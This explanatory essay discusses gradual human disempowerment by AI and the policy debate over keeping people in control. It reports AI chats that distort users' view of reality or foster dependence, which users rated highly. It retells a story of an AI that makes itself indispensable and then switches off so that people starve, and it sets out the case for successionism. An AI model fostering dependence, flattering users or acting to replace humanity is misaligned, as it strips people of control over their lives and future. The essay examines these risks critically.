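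Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI risked badly distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Yet ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If each had only one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly, that would be 80,000 bad conversations a week.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may only reflect a change in who was rating them. Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one, so companies that train AI to produce answers people like may also train it to encourage this kind of dependence.

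This evidence counts against the hope that people will notice gradual disempowerment and fix it as it emerges, because the people affected often liked it. But one person's badly judged text message doesn't weaken democracy, and none of this evidence measures whether humanity is losing influence over its economy or governments.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the small problem could grow into the large one. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI suggests, and the teams work faster than people without AI, then more and more of the world's work would reflect the AI's judgments, even if every document still had a person's name on it.

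### Relying on something that can stop

A superintelligence could have great power over people without threatening them. In Stock's story, an AI spends a century making itself indispensable and then switches itself off. Its victims never fight back, because they don't know that it has attacked them and are too busy looking for food. Most of the survivors soon starve, because they have no seeds, no simple tools, and no idea how to farm.

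Stock tells the story to show how easily an AI could kill everyone, but the AI's motive hardly matters to the people in the story. They would also die if it broke down or lost a war with another AI. The AI would never need to switch itself off to get its way, because people would depend on it too much to refuse. This is domination in Bales's sense, even if everyone lives in comfort and the AI never makes a demand.

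Agüera y Arcas finds the same weakness in today's world. In the chapter published by Antikythera, he compares how the United States would have fared in 1924 and in 2024 if an electromagnetic pulse had destroyed most electronics. In 1924 only half of American homes had electricity and the most important infrastructure was mechanical, so the country would have managed. In 2024 the pulse would have stopped the water pumps, lorries, farms and refineries. Americans became this dependent within a single lifetime, without deciding to.

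They got a great deal in return. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 60 years in 1924 to nearly 80 in 2024. Independence can also be cruel. The Pirahã of the Amazon expect everyone to look after themselves. Agüera y Arcas retells the linguist Daniel Everett's account of a woman whose baby was in the wrong position for birth. She screamed for a day on a riverbank, but nobody came, and the Pirahã stopped a Western visitor from going to her. She and the baby died in the night.

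Dependence isn't bad in itself, and few people would give up hospitals to escape it. But depending on a superintelligence would be riskier than depending on an electricity grid. A grid has no goals, and the engineers who run it need the power as much as their customers do, whereas a superintelligence might have its own goals and its own power supply.

People could reduce the danger by keeping some water pumps, farms and factories that work without AI, and training people to run them. Seed banks already exist for a similar reason. But the spare equipment would cost money every year and seem useless until it was needed, and companies and governments under pressure tend to cut that kind of expense.

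### The case for letting AI inherit the world

Successionism is the view that humans shouldn't mind losing control, or even dying out, if better minds take their place. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to this view, describes an argument between Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page, as reported by the New York Times. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital beings. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans had succeeded earlier species and it was "kind of arrogant" to expect to last for ever.

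The best case for successionism starts from the fact that nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century whatever happens with AI. People accept that their descendants will run the world and may find today's values quaint, and they mostly hope those descendants will live well. If an AI could think and love more deeply than any human, its lack of DNA seems a poor reason to disqualify it as an heir. Minds that didn't need air or food could also live around stars that humans may never reach, so there could eventually be far more good lives than humans could ever have. The change needn't involve killing anyone, since people might have fewer children while AI took on more of the world's work.

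Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, held a meeting on this idea in San Francisco in June 2025. He called the meeting "Worthy Successor", his term for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Faggella thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He wants AI development to slow down until people know how to build something that deserves to replace them.

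Yudkowsky and Soares say they also care about minds of every kind, including those that run on computer chips, and they call a future locked into twenty-first-century values dystopian. But they argue that valuing other minds doesn't make every successor good. A superintelligence might not be conscious, in which case it would have no life to enjoy. Even a conscious one might not want to create other happy beings. Most possible minds don't care about variety or tolerance, so the first superintelligence might use its head start to prevent any other civilisation, human or alien, from existing near it. Someone who wants a universe full of different minds therefore has good reason not to hand it to the first superintelligence anyone builds.

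This is a convincing answer to Page's view as the Times reported it. Winning a competition for resources shows only that the winner is good at competing, not that it deserved to win. Fire ants, for example, have driven out native ants across much of the American South.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree less with Faggella, who also thinks most possible successors would be unworthy. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. An AI that had learned from human writing could describe joy and grief beautifully whether or not it felt anything, so people might hand the world to a successor with no inner life and never find out.

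Even a worthy successor wouldn't have a right to kill the people already here. Parents may hope their children outdo them without agreeing to be killed by them. The peaceful version of successionism avoids this objection and is much harder to dismiss. But it requires the successors to be patient and people to have a real choice, which people wouldn't have if they had already lost their influence.

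### What leaders said in late 2026

By the end of 2026, some people building AI were publicly rejecting a handover. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

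NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman think limits are necessary because humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

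In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman and Brockman rejected a gradual handover to AI, and Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A well-kept Labrador has good food, medical care and people who love it, so he was objecting to losing influence even when welfare is high.

The proposal would measure AI mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models became better than humans at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most other things. OpenAI says it would use other tests as well.

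On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
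- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. His most urgent concern is AI that builds better AI without human involvement. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to oversee it.

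The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, had already rejected such an agreement. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his country would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". More than 20 other countries, including Germany and Canada but not Britain, backed a separate plan for global rules led by Norway and Finland.

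Without an agreement, a company that slows down for safety may fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

Altman and Burnham both want people to stay in control. If only a handful of executives and officials directed a superintelligence, people would still be in control, but nearly everyone would have lost their influence over the future. Altman and Brockman say that competition among AI companies helps prevent power from becoming too concentrated, but Kulveit and colleagues also see competition as one of the main reasons companies and governments would replace people with AI.
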